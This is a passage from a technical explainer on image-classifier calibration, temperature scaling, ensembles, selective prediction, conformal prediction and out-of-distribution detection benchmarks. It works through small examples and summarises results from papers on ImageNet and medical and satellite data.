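| 40 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.06, or 6 percentage points. For risky uses, Guo and colleagues also define the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group and is 0.1 here.

A low ECE can hide differences in accuracy between kinds of picture. If half of the 40 pictures in the second row are bright, with an accuracy of 80%, and half are dark, with an accuracy of 40%, the gap is still zero. A useless model can also have an ECE of zero. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so a model that gives every class a probability of 0.1% is right on one picture in a thousand, which matches its confidence. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) warn about such solutions in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*

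The number of groups also affects the ECE, because more groups means fewer pictures in each, and chance creates larger gaps between confidence and accuracy in small groups. With 400 pictures in a group and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy is off by about 1.6 points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model would not get an ECE of zero.

Researchers often also report the Brier score, which needs no groups. For one picture, it is the sum over all classes of (p_k − y_k)², where p_k is the probability the model gives class k, and y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. A model's score is the average over all pictures. It ranges from 0 to 2, and lower is better. (Some definitions also divide by the number of classes.) On average, a model gets its best Brier score by stating the true probabilities, so the uninformative model above scores poorly, at 0.999. But a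 more accurate model usually gets a better Brier score even if its calibration is no better, which is why many papers give both numbers.

### Dividing by a temperature

Temperature scaling is the least computationally demanding way to correct a network's confidence. It divides the network's class scores, called logits, by a single number, the temperature T, before the softmax step. For a picture with logits of 4, 2 and 0 for three classes, the results are as follows.

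| Temperature | Probabilities | Brier score if the first class is right | Brier score if the second is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.53 |
| T = 2 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.18 | 1.02 |

The classes stay in the same order, so the prediction and the accuracy don't change. The higher temperature worsens the score a little when the first class is right and improves it by more when that class is wrong. If the second class were right on more than about 23% of such pictures, and the first on the rest, T = 2 would give the better average score.

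A developer chooses T by running the network on labelled pictures it didn't train on and picking the value that makes their labels most probable. Picking the value takes a fraction of a second. Raising T lowers the network's confidence, and a T of 1 leaves it unchanged.

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were usually well calibrated when choosing between two classes. Guo and colleagues tested the calibration of networks that were new in 2017 and found that they were clearly overconfident.

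| Network | Pictures | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | ImageNet | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| LeNet-5, a design from 1998 | CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 2.0% |

On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes, deeper and wider networks had a higher ECE even as they made fewer mistakes. This is probably because a large network that already gets nearly every training picture right can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence, though Guo and colleagues don't claim to have proved this. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities on test pictures got worse.

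They also tried more flexible corrections. One of them, matrix scaling, computes each class's new logit from all the old ones, which takes about a million adjustable numbers on ImageNet. The fitting did not converge there, and on CIFAR-100 matrix scaling raised ResNet-110's ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the few pictures available for fitting. Adjusting a single number worked better because the networks were overconfident in much the same way on all kinds of pictures.

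Their method assumes that the pictures used to choose T come from the same distribution as the pictures met later.

### Averaging several networks

Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption fails. They fitted temperatures on undamaged pictures, then measured calibration on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 kinds of artificial damage at five strengths.

They compared temperature scaling with deep ensembles, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had proposed in 2017. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Suppose five networks each give "whippet" a probability of 0.9 on a clear photograph, so the average is also 0.9. On a blurred copy, three of them still give "whippet" 0.9, while the other two give "greyhound" 0.9 and "whippet" 0.05. The average for "whippet" falls to (3 × 0.9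 + 2 × 0.05) / 5 = 0.56. Each network still gives its top label 0.9, but their disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence.

The third method in the table uses dropout, which randomly switches off units in a network. AlexNet used it only in training, but here it stays on afterward, and the developer averages the outputs of many runs of one network. All the networks are ResNet-50s, and each ensemble has ten of them.

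| Method | ECE, milder cases | ECE, median | ECE, worse cases | Brier score, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |

"Milder" and "worse" are the lower and upper quartiles over the 80 combinations of damage and strength. Temperature scaling still beats the plain network, but its average gap is about 13 points or more in a quarter of the cases, because T stays the same when accuracy falls sharply. The ensemble's gap is about 5 points at the upper quartile. Dropout does well on ECE but has a worse median Brier score than the plain network, so its probabilities were closer to its accuracy on average but less informative about individual pictures.

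Size alone does not seem to explain why ensembles do better. Ovadia and colleagues tested networks with twice as many kernels per layer on CIFAR-10, and these were no better calibrated than the originals when the images were heavily damaged. The main drawback of an ensemble is that ten networks need ten times the computation and storage of one, though most of the benefit came from the first five.

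The study also found that methods with better calibration on clean images usually weren't better calibrated on damaged ones. A developer who compares calibration methods on a clean validation set may therefore choose the wrong one.

### Did newer designs fix the problem?

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 models and found that the best recent ones were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. The Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, two model families without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Their calibration also worsened more slowly as the damage to the images in ImageNet-C increased.

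Across these families, the models that were best calibrated on ordinary pictures also tended to be best calibrated on shifted ones. This seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues, but they applied different methods to the same network, while Minderer and colleagues compared different networks.

Bigger training sets didn't explain the improvement in calibration. Minderer and colleagues pretrained one ResNet-based model on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million pictures. After temperature scaling, the three versions had expected calibration errors of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. They suggest that the network's design plays an important part, though they call this speculation.

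Four years later, *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older networks with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, and found that the newer ones were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt was more accurate than ViT, one of the older networks (86.2% against 81.8%), but had a higher expected calibration error, or ECE (0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for ViT.

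The newer networks' calibration improved on ImageNet-V2, the repeat of the validation set. Their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Hekler and colleagues' explanation is that a shift in the images lowers accuracy more than confidence, which worsens an overconfident network's calibration but partly cancels an underconfident network's error.

The same explanation predicts trouble for temperature scaling, as a made-up example shows.

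| Pictures | Accuracy | Confidence before scaling | Confidence after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86% | 77% | 86% |
| Shifted | 65% | 66% | 77% |

Scaling removes the 9-point gap on ordinary pictures, but it also removes the margin that would have offset the shift, so it creates a 12-point gap on shifted pictures.

EVA behaved similarly. On the two strongest levels of damage in ImageNet-C, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034, and three other, more elaborate corrections also raised it. For ConvNeXt, the corrections still improved calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. ResNet and ViT still benefited on both sets, as expected for networks that start out overconfident.

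Hekler and colleagues nevertheless recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling. This is reasonable if the pictures will change only moderately, but their own ImageNet-A result is a reason to doubt it if the changes may be large.

Nobody has isolated the cause of the underconfidence. The newer networks differ from the older ones in design, pretraining and training tricks all at once. Hekler and colleagues think the training matters more than the design, because the pattern disappeared when they adapted the networks to medical pictures. On damaged photographs of skin lesions, calibration again got worse as accuracy fell, even for ConvNeXt and BEiT. They point to extensive pretraining on similar pictures. But the ViT in their comparison was also pretrained on the large ImageNet collection, much as the newer three were, and it behaved like the older networks. The amount of pretraining data therefore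 can't fully explain the underconfidence.

Their medical results are also evidence against choosing a network by its calibration on ImageNet. On all four medical tasks, the two convolutional networks were better calibrated than the two transformers, regardless of generation.

### Calibrated here or calibrated there

In the made-up example, no single temperature closes the gap on both kinds of pictures. A developer who leaves confidence low does well under the shift but badly without it. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found this kind of trade-off on several of eight tasks. They trained 420 models and, instead of artificial damage, used real changes such as mammograms from another scanner, tissue samples with another stain and camera-trap pictures from other places.

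Their most effective correction for a single network was to add photographs of textures, which had nothing to do with the task, to the ordinary pictures used to fit the temperature. They added about one texture for every ten ordinary pictures. This improved calibration on the shifted pictures across the tasks, even for chest X-rays. Plain temperature scaling with the textures was at least as good as a newer method designed for shifts. No class is right for a picture of bark or cloth, so adding these pictures probably pushes the fit towards lower confidence everywhere. That would also explain why calibration on ordinary pictures sometimes got substantially worse.

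Two training methods that hold confidence down had a similar effect. Label smoothing sets the target for the labelled class slightly below 100%. With 17 classes and the setting that Roschewitz and colleagues used, the target is 95.3% for the labelled class and 0.3% for each of the others. Entropy regularisation rewards the model for spreading probability over several classes. When the team used both methods without correcting confidence after training, the ECE on shifted pictures was about half that of ordinary training on two of the eight tasks, and the lowest of all the training methods on seven. When they also corrected confidence after training, no training method was consistently better than another.

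Starting from a large pretrained model such as CLIP or DINOv2 gave better calibration than training from scratch. So did ensembles, even with only three networks. For ensembles the order of steps mattered:

- Fitting a temperature for each network and then averaging gave better calibration on shifted pictures.
- Averaging first and then fitting one temperature gave better calibration on ordinary pictures in most of the tasks.

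The margin from the made-up example may also explain this. Averaging individually calibrated networks tends to give an ensemble that is somewhat underconfident on ordinary pictures. This leaves a margin for a shift, which fitting a temperature afterwards removes. Adding textures to the fit usually made ensembles worse, perhaps because it lowered their confidence a second time.

Some researchers try to avoid the trade-off during training. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) remove fine detail from some of the training pictures because they think networks become overconfident by relying on details that a shift alters. This alone makes the network underconfident on ordinary pictures, so at each training step they check whether the planned weight change would worsen calibration on unfiltered pictures,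 and if so they remove the part responsible. They report a 40% lower calibration error on tissue samples from a new hospital. Their tests with artificial damage used CIFAR and a reduced version of ImageNet with small pictures, so it is unclear how well the method works on full-sized ones.

Evidence from satellite pictures is more discouraging. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested 16 networks, 15 of them pretrained, under simulated cloud and other disturbances. On two of their datasets, networks pretrained on satellite pictures and networks pretrained on everyday photographs had almost the same expected calibration error (ECE) without clouds, 0.023 and 0.024. Under heavy cloud, the ECE rose to 0.44 for the networks pretrained on satellite pictures and 0.25 for those pretrained on everyday photographs. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles made up for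 the loss of calibration. A third method roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear pictures.

Ensembles thus did well on ImageNet-C and on the eight tasks but not here. They depend on disagreement among their networks, and these networks all used the same fixed pretrained features, which limited how much they could disagree.

### Letting the classifier decline

A hospital uses selective prediction when it accepts a classifier's answer only if the confidence reaches a cut-off, and sends the remaining scans to a doctor. Coverage is the share of scans on which the classifier's answer is accepted, and selective risk is the classifier's error rate on those scans.

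In the earlier ECE example of 100 pictures, the classifier made 12 mistakes on the 60 pictures with a confidence of 0.9 and 16 on the 40 with a confidence of 0.6.

| Cut-off | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 20% |

A user who took the 0.9 literally would expect an error rate of 10% among the accepted answers and get 20%. Calibration is useful for predicting the risk, but it doesn't make a classifier good at declining. If the classifier gave all 100 pictures a confidence of 0.72, equal to its accuracy, it would be perfectly calibrated, but no cut-off could separate right answers from wrong ones. Declining well depends on how confidence ranks the answers. With a perfect ranking, the 72 correct answers would come first, and the user could have 72% coverage with no mistakes.

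The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. The area under it (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage. In the example it is 0.219 if the order within each group is random. Even a perfect ranking would have an area above zero, since at full coverage the classifier must also answer the 28 pictures it gets wrong. For an error rate e, the minimum area is e + (1 − e) × ln(1 − e), or 0.043 here. The difference between the AURC and this minimum, 0.175, is the excess AURC, which measures the quality of the ranking without penalising the classifier again for its error rate.

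Temperature scaling can do little to improve the ranking of pictures by confidence. It can change which of two pictures has the higher confidence, though it never reorders the classes within a picture. Suppose one picture's top class has one serious rival, two logits behind, and another picture's top class has two rivals, each three logits behind. At T = 1 the second picture has the higher confidence, 0.91 against 0.88. At T = 2 the first picture does, 0.73 against 0.69. T is not chosen to get this order right, so any effect on the risk-coverage curve is accidental.

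### Confident mistakes on changed pictures

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, examined how well confidence ranks answers when ImageNet's pictures change. They tested five networks under 77 conditions each, made up of the 75 combinations of damage type and strength in ImageNet-C, plus ImageNet-A and the renditions in ImageNet-R. Besides excess AURC, they report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 if confidence were assigned at random.

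For a ViT the average AUROC was 0.854, so in about one in seven pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the wrong one had the higher confidence. Shin and Kim compared confidence with 18 other ways of scoring an answer, many of them developed to recognise pictures of unknown classes. Most were worse than plain confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. One, which compares a picture with its nearest neighbours among the training pictures, was no better than guessing on the ViT.

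Confidence is hard to beat but leaves out much of what the network computes. The layer before the logits in this ViT describes each picture by 768 numbers, its features. Confidence reduces these to one number, and two pictures can have very different features but the same confidence. Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, tries to recover some of the missing information:

1. It takes the features of all training pictures that the network classified correctly, finds the 512 directions in which they vary most, and removes them. Those directions mostly separate the classes, which confidence already reflects.
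2. For a new picture, it compares what remains with the remainders of correctly classified training pictures of the predicted class, and measures the distance to the 100th nearest.
3. It converts this distance and the confidence into percentiles, using ordinary validation pictures, and combines them with a weight chosen on the same pictures.

The table gives averages over the 77 conditions, with excess AURC multiplied by 1,000, as Shin and Kim report it. On that scale, the small example above would score 175.

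| Network | Excess AURC, confidence alone | With CANARY | AUROC, confidence alone | With CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 0.854 | 0.855 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 61.4 | 56.9 | 0.853 | 0.858 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.5 | 78.0 | 0.832 | 0.841 |

Measured by excess AURC, CANARY did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and condition. The gains are small, and they are smallest where confidence already ranks well. They were larger on new pictures, such as those in ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, than on artificially damaged ones, but this difference barely shows in the averages because 75 of the 77 conditions are artificial. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the method can't catch a mistake if the picture looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

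AUROC and excess AURC are calculated over every possible confidence cut-off, but a working system uses only one, which its developers usually chose using familiar pictures. A shift in the pictures can make that cut-off useless even if the ranking remains good. Lehmann and colleagues observed this with the heaviest cloud they tested, where accuracy fell to 15% but confidence stayed so high that the networks still answered nearly every picture. A doctor who relied on such a system to refer difficult cases would receive hardly any of them.

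### A set of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of one label and a confidence, and it guarantees how often the set will contain the right label. The guarantee holds for any classifier, however badly calibrated. The simplest version works as follows for a target of 90%.

1. Set aside labelled pictures that the classifier didn't train on, say 999 of them.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. A high score means that the classifier did badly on that picture.
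3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with n pictures and a target of 1 − α, the rank is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new picture, output every label whose score would be at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.92, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.08. For the picture with probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, the set contains the first two labels. A photograph of a small brown terrier might get five or six breeds, and a picture gets an empty set if no class reaches 0.08.

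The new picture's set contains the correct label exactly when that label's score is at or below the cut-off. If the new picture and the 999 others are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely, then the new picture's score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. The chance that it is among the lowest 900, and so at or below the cut-off, is 90%. Ties can only raise this chance. The proof does not depend on how good the classifier is, but a poor one gets a high cut-off and produces sets too large to be helpful.

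Statisticians also call this 90% "coverage", but in selective prediction that word means the share of pictures that a classifier answers. The 90% is an average over possible choices of the 999 pictures, and for one particular choice the true figure typically differs from it by about a point. It is also an average over kinds of pictures. About 12% of ImageNet's pictures show dogs, so the sets could contain the right label for only 60% of the dog pictures and 94% of the others and still reach 90% overall. A developer who needs 90% for dogs can calculate a separate cut-off from dog pictures, if there are enough of them.

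The guarantee also applies to the recorded label, not the object in the picture. If a label in the held-out set is wrong, the method treats the wrong name as the one to include.

The organisers split one pool of pictures at random into ImageNet's validation and test sets, so a cut-off chosen on the validation set also works on the test set. Pictures taken with a new camera or on a foggy morning are not exchangeable with the held-out ones. Their scores tend to be higher, so a new picture's rank is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere, and the proof fails at that step. The sets then contain the correct label only as often as that label gets a probability of at least 0.08, which might be for 70% of the new pictures.

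The size of the sets may not reveal a problem. If a shift makes the classifier less confident, more labels usually pass the cut-off and the sets grow. But if the classifier gives a wrong label a confidence of 0.99, the set contains only that label and is as small as the set for an easy picture. If the object belongs to none of the 1,000 classes, no set can contain the correct label.

In a few cases, the developer can restore the guarantee without new labels. If only the class frequencies have changed and the developer knows the new ones, weighting the held-out scores to match is enough. If the objects look different, the usual remedy is to label a sample from the new source and recalculate the cut-off. A few hundred pictures are enough for a rough cut-off, and the developer can use the same sample to set a new temperature and a new cut-off for declining to answer.

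## Can a classifier tell that it has never seen this kind of object?

A network trained on ImageNet-1k divides its probability among 1,000 classes, so some class always gets the highest score, whatever the picture shows. Fur seals aren't among those classes, so the network labels a photograph of one as something else, often "sea lion".

A network is unlikely to spread its probability evenly across the classes when shown an unfamiliar kind of object, because the softmax formula uses exponentials. If 999 classes have a logit of 0 and one has a logit of 7, the network's confidence is 52%. Raising that one logit to 10 gives 96%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%.

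A "none of these" class would need training pictures, and *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) points out that the possible examples are endless. Most researchers therefore leave the network unchanged and compute a score from its outputs that should be high for familiar objects and low for unfamiliar ones. This is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a name that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits to Hendrycks and Gimpel.

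### The standard test

Researchers take ImageNet's validation pictures as the known data and another dataset, with other classes, as the unknown data. They compute a score for every picture and report two measures:

- AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen known picture has a higher score than a randomly chosen unknown one, so guessing still gives 50%.
- FPR95 is the share of unknown pictures that the detector accepts when its cut-off accepts 95% of the known ones. Lower is better.

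Suppose four known pictures score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and three unknown ones score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The known picture has the higher score in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. But a cut-off that accepts all four known pictures has to be 0.4 or lower, so it also accepts at least two of the three unknown ones. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring known pictures, which barely affect AUROC.

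Many methods also have settings to tune, and several early studies chose them using the test pictures. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a shared testing program, sets aside 5,000 ImageNet pictures and some unknown classes for tuning and tests on the rest.

### When unknown objects are rare

Hendrycks and Gimpel loosely call an AUROC of 90% or more "excellent". Suppose a detector reaches exactly 90%, and the scores of known and unknown pictures follow two bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that accepts 95% of known pictures then also accepts 43% of unknown ones. The table shows what happens to 10,000 pictures.

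| Unknown pictures | Cut-off | Known pictures flagged | Unknown pictures flagged | Unknown pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Accepts 95% of known pictures | 250 | 2,833 | 2,167 |
| 100 | Accepts 95% of known pictures | 495 | 57 | 43 |
| 100 | Flags 100 pictures in all | 73 | 27 | 73 |

When half the pictures show unknown objects, 92% of the flags are right, but that falls to about 10% when only 1% do. If reviewers can check only 100 flagged pictures, they have to lower the cut-off, and 73 of the 100 unknown objects go unflagged.

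The AUROC is 90% in every row because it doesn't depend on how common unknown pictures are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned about this and reported a second measure that does depend on it. Nobody knows in advance what share of pictures will be unknown when a classifier is in use. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, model the incoming pictures as a mixture, (1 − π) × known + π × unknown, where π, the unknown share, could be anything from 0 to 1.

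### Three ways to score a picture

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which earlier sections call confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it because classifiers tend to give lower confidence to pictures of unknown objects than to pictures of known ones, even when the confidence is far too high to treat as the probability of being correct.

The energy score uses the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. It is log(Σ exp(z_k)), where z_k is the logit for class k and the sum covers all classes. This is the energy with its sign reversed. If one picture has logits of 10, 8 and 6 for three classes and another has 4, 2 and 0, softmax gives both a confidence of 0.87, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Their energy scores are 10.1 and 4.1. If unknown objects activate the network less strongly than known ones, the second picture is more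 likely to be unknown.

Distance scores use the features instead of the logits. For the Mahalanobis distance, the developer computes the average features of each class's training pictures and how widely the features vary around those averages. A new picture's score is its distance to the nearest class average, with the sign reversed. Deviations count for less in directions where the training pictures vary a lot. If the standard deviation is 1 along one feature and 3 along another, a deviation of 3 units adds 9 to the squared distance along the first feature but only 1 along the second.

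Other methods alter the features before computing an energy score. ASH, for example, sets the small values to zero.

### Near and far

Zhang and colleagues compared such methods on two groups of unknown pictures: near sets, which are hard to tell from the known data, and far sets, which are easier. They found no clear way to sort the sets by meaning for ImageNet, with its 1,000 varied classes, so they sorted them by how well detectors did on them. These are the AUROCs for one ResNet-50.

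| Method | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Distance to nearest training pictures | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH leads MSP by 10.5 points on the far sets and by 2.2 on the near ones. The ranking of the methods also changes between datasets. On CIFAR-10, ASH does much worse than MSP, and a method that measures the distance to the nearest training pictures does better than both. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is "no single winner".

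Theory gives a reason to expect the difference between near and far sets. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that no method can learn to detect unknown data in general from known examples alone, even if known and unknown data never overlap. A method can learn to do so if a fixed minimum distance separates the two, though there may be no fixed limit on the number of examples it needs. A detector that works must therefore rely on some assumption about how unknown objects differ from known ones, and a test with only far sets hardly checks that assumption.

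### Familiar objects among the unknown

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports that many of the supposedly unknown pictures in the common test sets contain ImageNet objects, based on a check of 400 random pictures from each set.

| Test set | Pictures with an object from ImageNet's 1,000 classes |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
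| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some classes overlap by definition. Places has "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay", and many of the fungi in Species are mushrooms, which ImageNet also lists. Other pictures include an ImageNet object by accident, such as a plane in a picture of the sky or a zebra in a picture of a "striped" texture.

ImageNet-O contains pictures from the full ImageNet collection to which a ResNet-50 confidently gave an ImageNet-1k class. Some of these pictures really do show such a class. The main cause seems to be the collection itself rather than the selection by confidence, because four other sets from the same collection have even higher shares of such pictures. For example, the collection's "police dog" pictures mostly show German shepherds, which are a class in ImageNet-1k, but WordNet doesn't link the two. One would expect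 the selection to favour such pictures too, much as Guo's failure screens favoured wrong labels.

Good detectors look worse than they are when test pictures that are meant to be unfamiliar contain familiar objects. In one picture of a flying fox, a ViT recognised the oranges in the background with high confidence, and the test counted this as a mistake. A ResNet-50 classified the animal as a squirrel monkey with low confidence and was marked correct for rejecting the picture. On Places, even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 57%, because it should accept 95% of the 59.5% of pictures that show familiar objects. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such pictures from their sample of Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for MSP and by 33.2 for the Mahalanobis distance, so the faulty set had also understated the lead of the Mahalanobis distance, the better method.

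The near group in *OpenOOD v1.5* consists of SSB-hard and a cleaner set. If 41.6% of SSB-hard is familiar, a perfect detector would score only about 79% on SSB-hard and average about 90% for the group. The low near-group scores in the earlier table are therefore partly due to flaws in the test.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 pictures in 64 classes. The three researchers checked every picture. Their best detector, a ViT with the Mahalanobis distance, still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, 84% of the doughnuts (as bagels) and 69% of the plates of spaghetti bolognese (as carbonara). People also find it hard to tell fur seals from sea lions, but they can usually tell doughnuts from bagels.

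They also tried artificial pictures that any detector should reject. With a ConvNeXt network, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black or plain white picture, while MSP accepted none. A blocked or broken camera could produce such pictures, and an average over ordinary photographs would not reveal that the detector accepts them.

### New objects or a new style?

Pictures of unknown objects from another source can differ from ImageNet's in style, framing or compression as well as in class. *OpenOOD v1.5* leaves out two image sets used in the 2017 paper on unreliable detection because visible artefacts made their pictures trivial to spot. That paper reported cutting FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%.

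Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to build a test set that differed from the contest pictures only in class. They took 31,807 pictures in 637 classes from the full ImageNet collection, whose builders had gathered them in the same way as the contest pictures. They left out all living things, because WordNet classifies them inconsistently. They also left out classes that look like a known one, such as viola, which looks like violin. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 13 convolutional networks.

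| Method | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 |

ViM combines features and logits. It beats MSP by 4.3 points on OpenImage-O, whose images come from another source, and ASH beats MSP by 5.5. Both leads disappear on ImageNet-OOD, where the best of the nine methods, Max-Cosine, beats MSP by 0.9 points.

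In the last column, the known pictures are ImageNet-R's paintings, toys and other renditions of known classes. Every score is below 50%, so these detectors usually rate a painting of a known animal as less familiar than a photograph of an unknown object. MSP is affected least. In one example, the network still classified an ostrich correctly after the picture was zoomed in, and its confidence stayed at 98%. ViM scored the original picture higher than 99% of ImageNet-OOD pictures, but scored the zoomed one higher than only 62% of them.

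The detector's purpose determines whether flagging such a picture is an error, and researchers have used the same name for detectors with different purposes.

| Picture | To find new classes | To find anything unlike the training pictures | To find wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a fur seal | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Sketch of a whippet, named correctly | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| Sketch of a whippet, named wrongly | Accept | Flag | Flag |
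| Ordinary photograph of a whippet, named wrongly | Accept | Accept | Flag |

Zhang and colleagues include a test that counts damaged and restyled pictures of known classes as known, and they found it much harder for every method. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a detector should flag both new classes and changed pictures of known ones. Flagging a whippet in fog, when whippets are a known class, is therefore an error in Zhang's test but correct by Mondal and Xie's standard.

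Yang and colleagues found that none of the newer methods beat MSP at finding wrong answers. Max-Logit, which uses the largest logit as its score, was 0.7 points better than MSP at separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, but 2.8 points worse when misclassified ImageNet pictures also had to be flagged. The two methods ranked the unknown pictures almost identically. Max-Logit's small lead came from giving higher scores to known pictures that the network had misclassified, whereas a user who wants to avoid mistakes would want those pictures to score lower.

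### The best method depends on the network

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 methods for detecting unfamiliar images, using eight sets of such images. They applied the methods to 56 networks that shared one design, ResNet-50, and were all trained on ImageNet, but in different ways. No method was best for every network.

Detection of unknown objects tended to improve with a classifier's accuracy only up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, although many researchers had assumed that more accurate classifiers are better at it. The rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.38 up to that point and −0.08 above it. Most of the networks below that point had gone through adversarial training, which lowers accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues describe the negative correlation as a decline, but a correlation this weak mainly means that further accuracy barely predicts detection.

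Some popular training methods seem to make unknown objects harder to detect. MixUp, which blends pairs of training pictures and their labels, narrows the range of the largest logits, so those of known and unknown pictures overlap more. It greatly worsened detection with ReAct, which clips unusually large features, but had a negligible effect on some other detection methods. Not all augmentation makes detection worse, and in *OpenOOD v1.5*, training with AugMix raised ASH's near AUROC from 78.2 to 82.2.

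The best method also depends on the network's design. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared methods on CIFAR and other small-image datasets. On convolutional networks, scores based on the gap between the top class and its rivals did best for near unknowns, and scores based on the position of the features became competitive for far ones. On ViTs, the leading scores measured how much of an image's features is lost when they are rebuilt from the main directions in the training data. Simple probabilities were best for finding wrong answers on both kinds of network, as they were on ImageNet.

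Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict which methods suit a network from how tightly its training pictures cluster by class, without using any unknown pictures. The gap between their shortlists and the best possible choice was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single method. This comparison is generous to the shortlists because it scores each one by its best method, which a user would still have to identify.

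Mondal and colleagues report that their own method ranks in the top three of 21 on every dataset and network they tested, and that no other method did. If other teams confirm this result, the method would be a sensible default. Small changes to a method can matter as much as the choice between methods. The Mahalanobis distance came last in the earlier *OpenOOD v1.5* table, but versions that first scale all feature vectors to the same length were the best choice for six of eight networks in a 2026 test.

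### Unknown objects from inside ImageNet

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tests this with unknown pictures from ImageNet's own validation set, so they have the same source as the known ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues started from 2,597 pictures that the ReImageNet annotators had marked as uncertain or as showing no listed class. Two people examined each picture using a language model's description, reverse image search and examples of similar classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They confirmed 655 pictures as unknown, including one of a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". They found a listed object in 962 others, so people also find this task hard.

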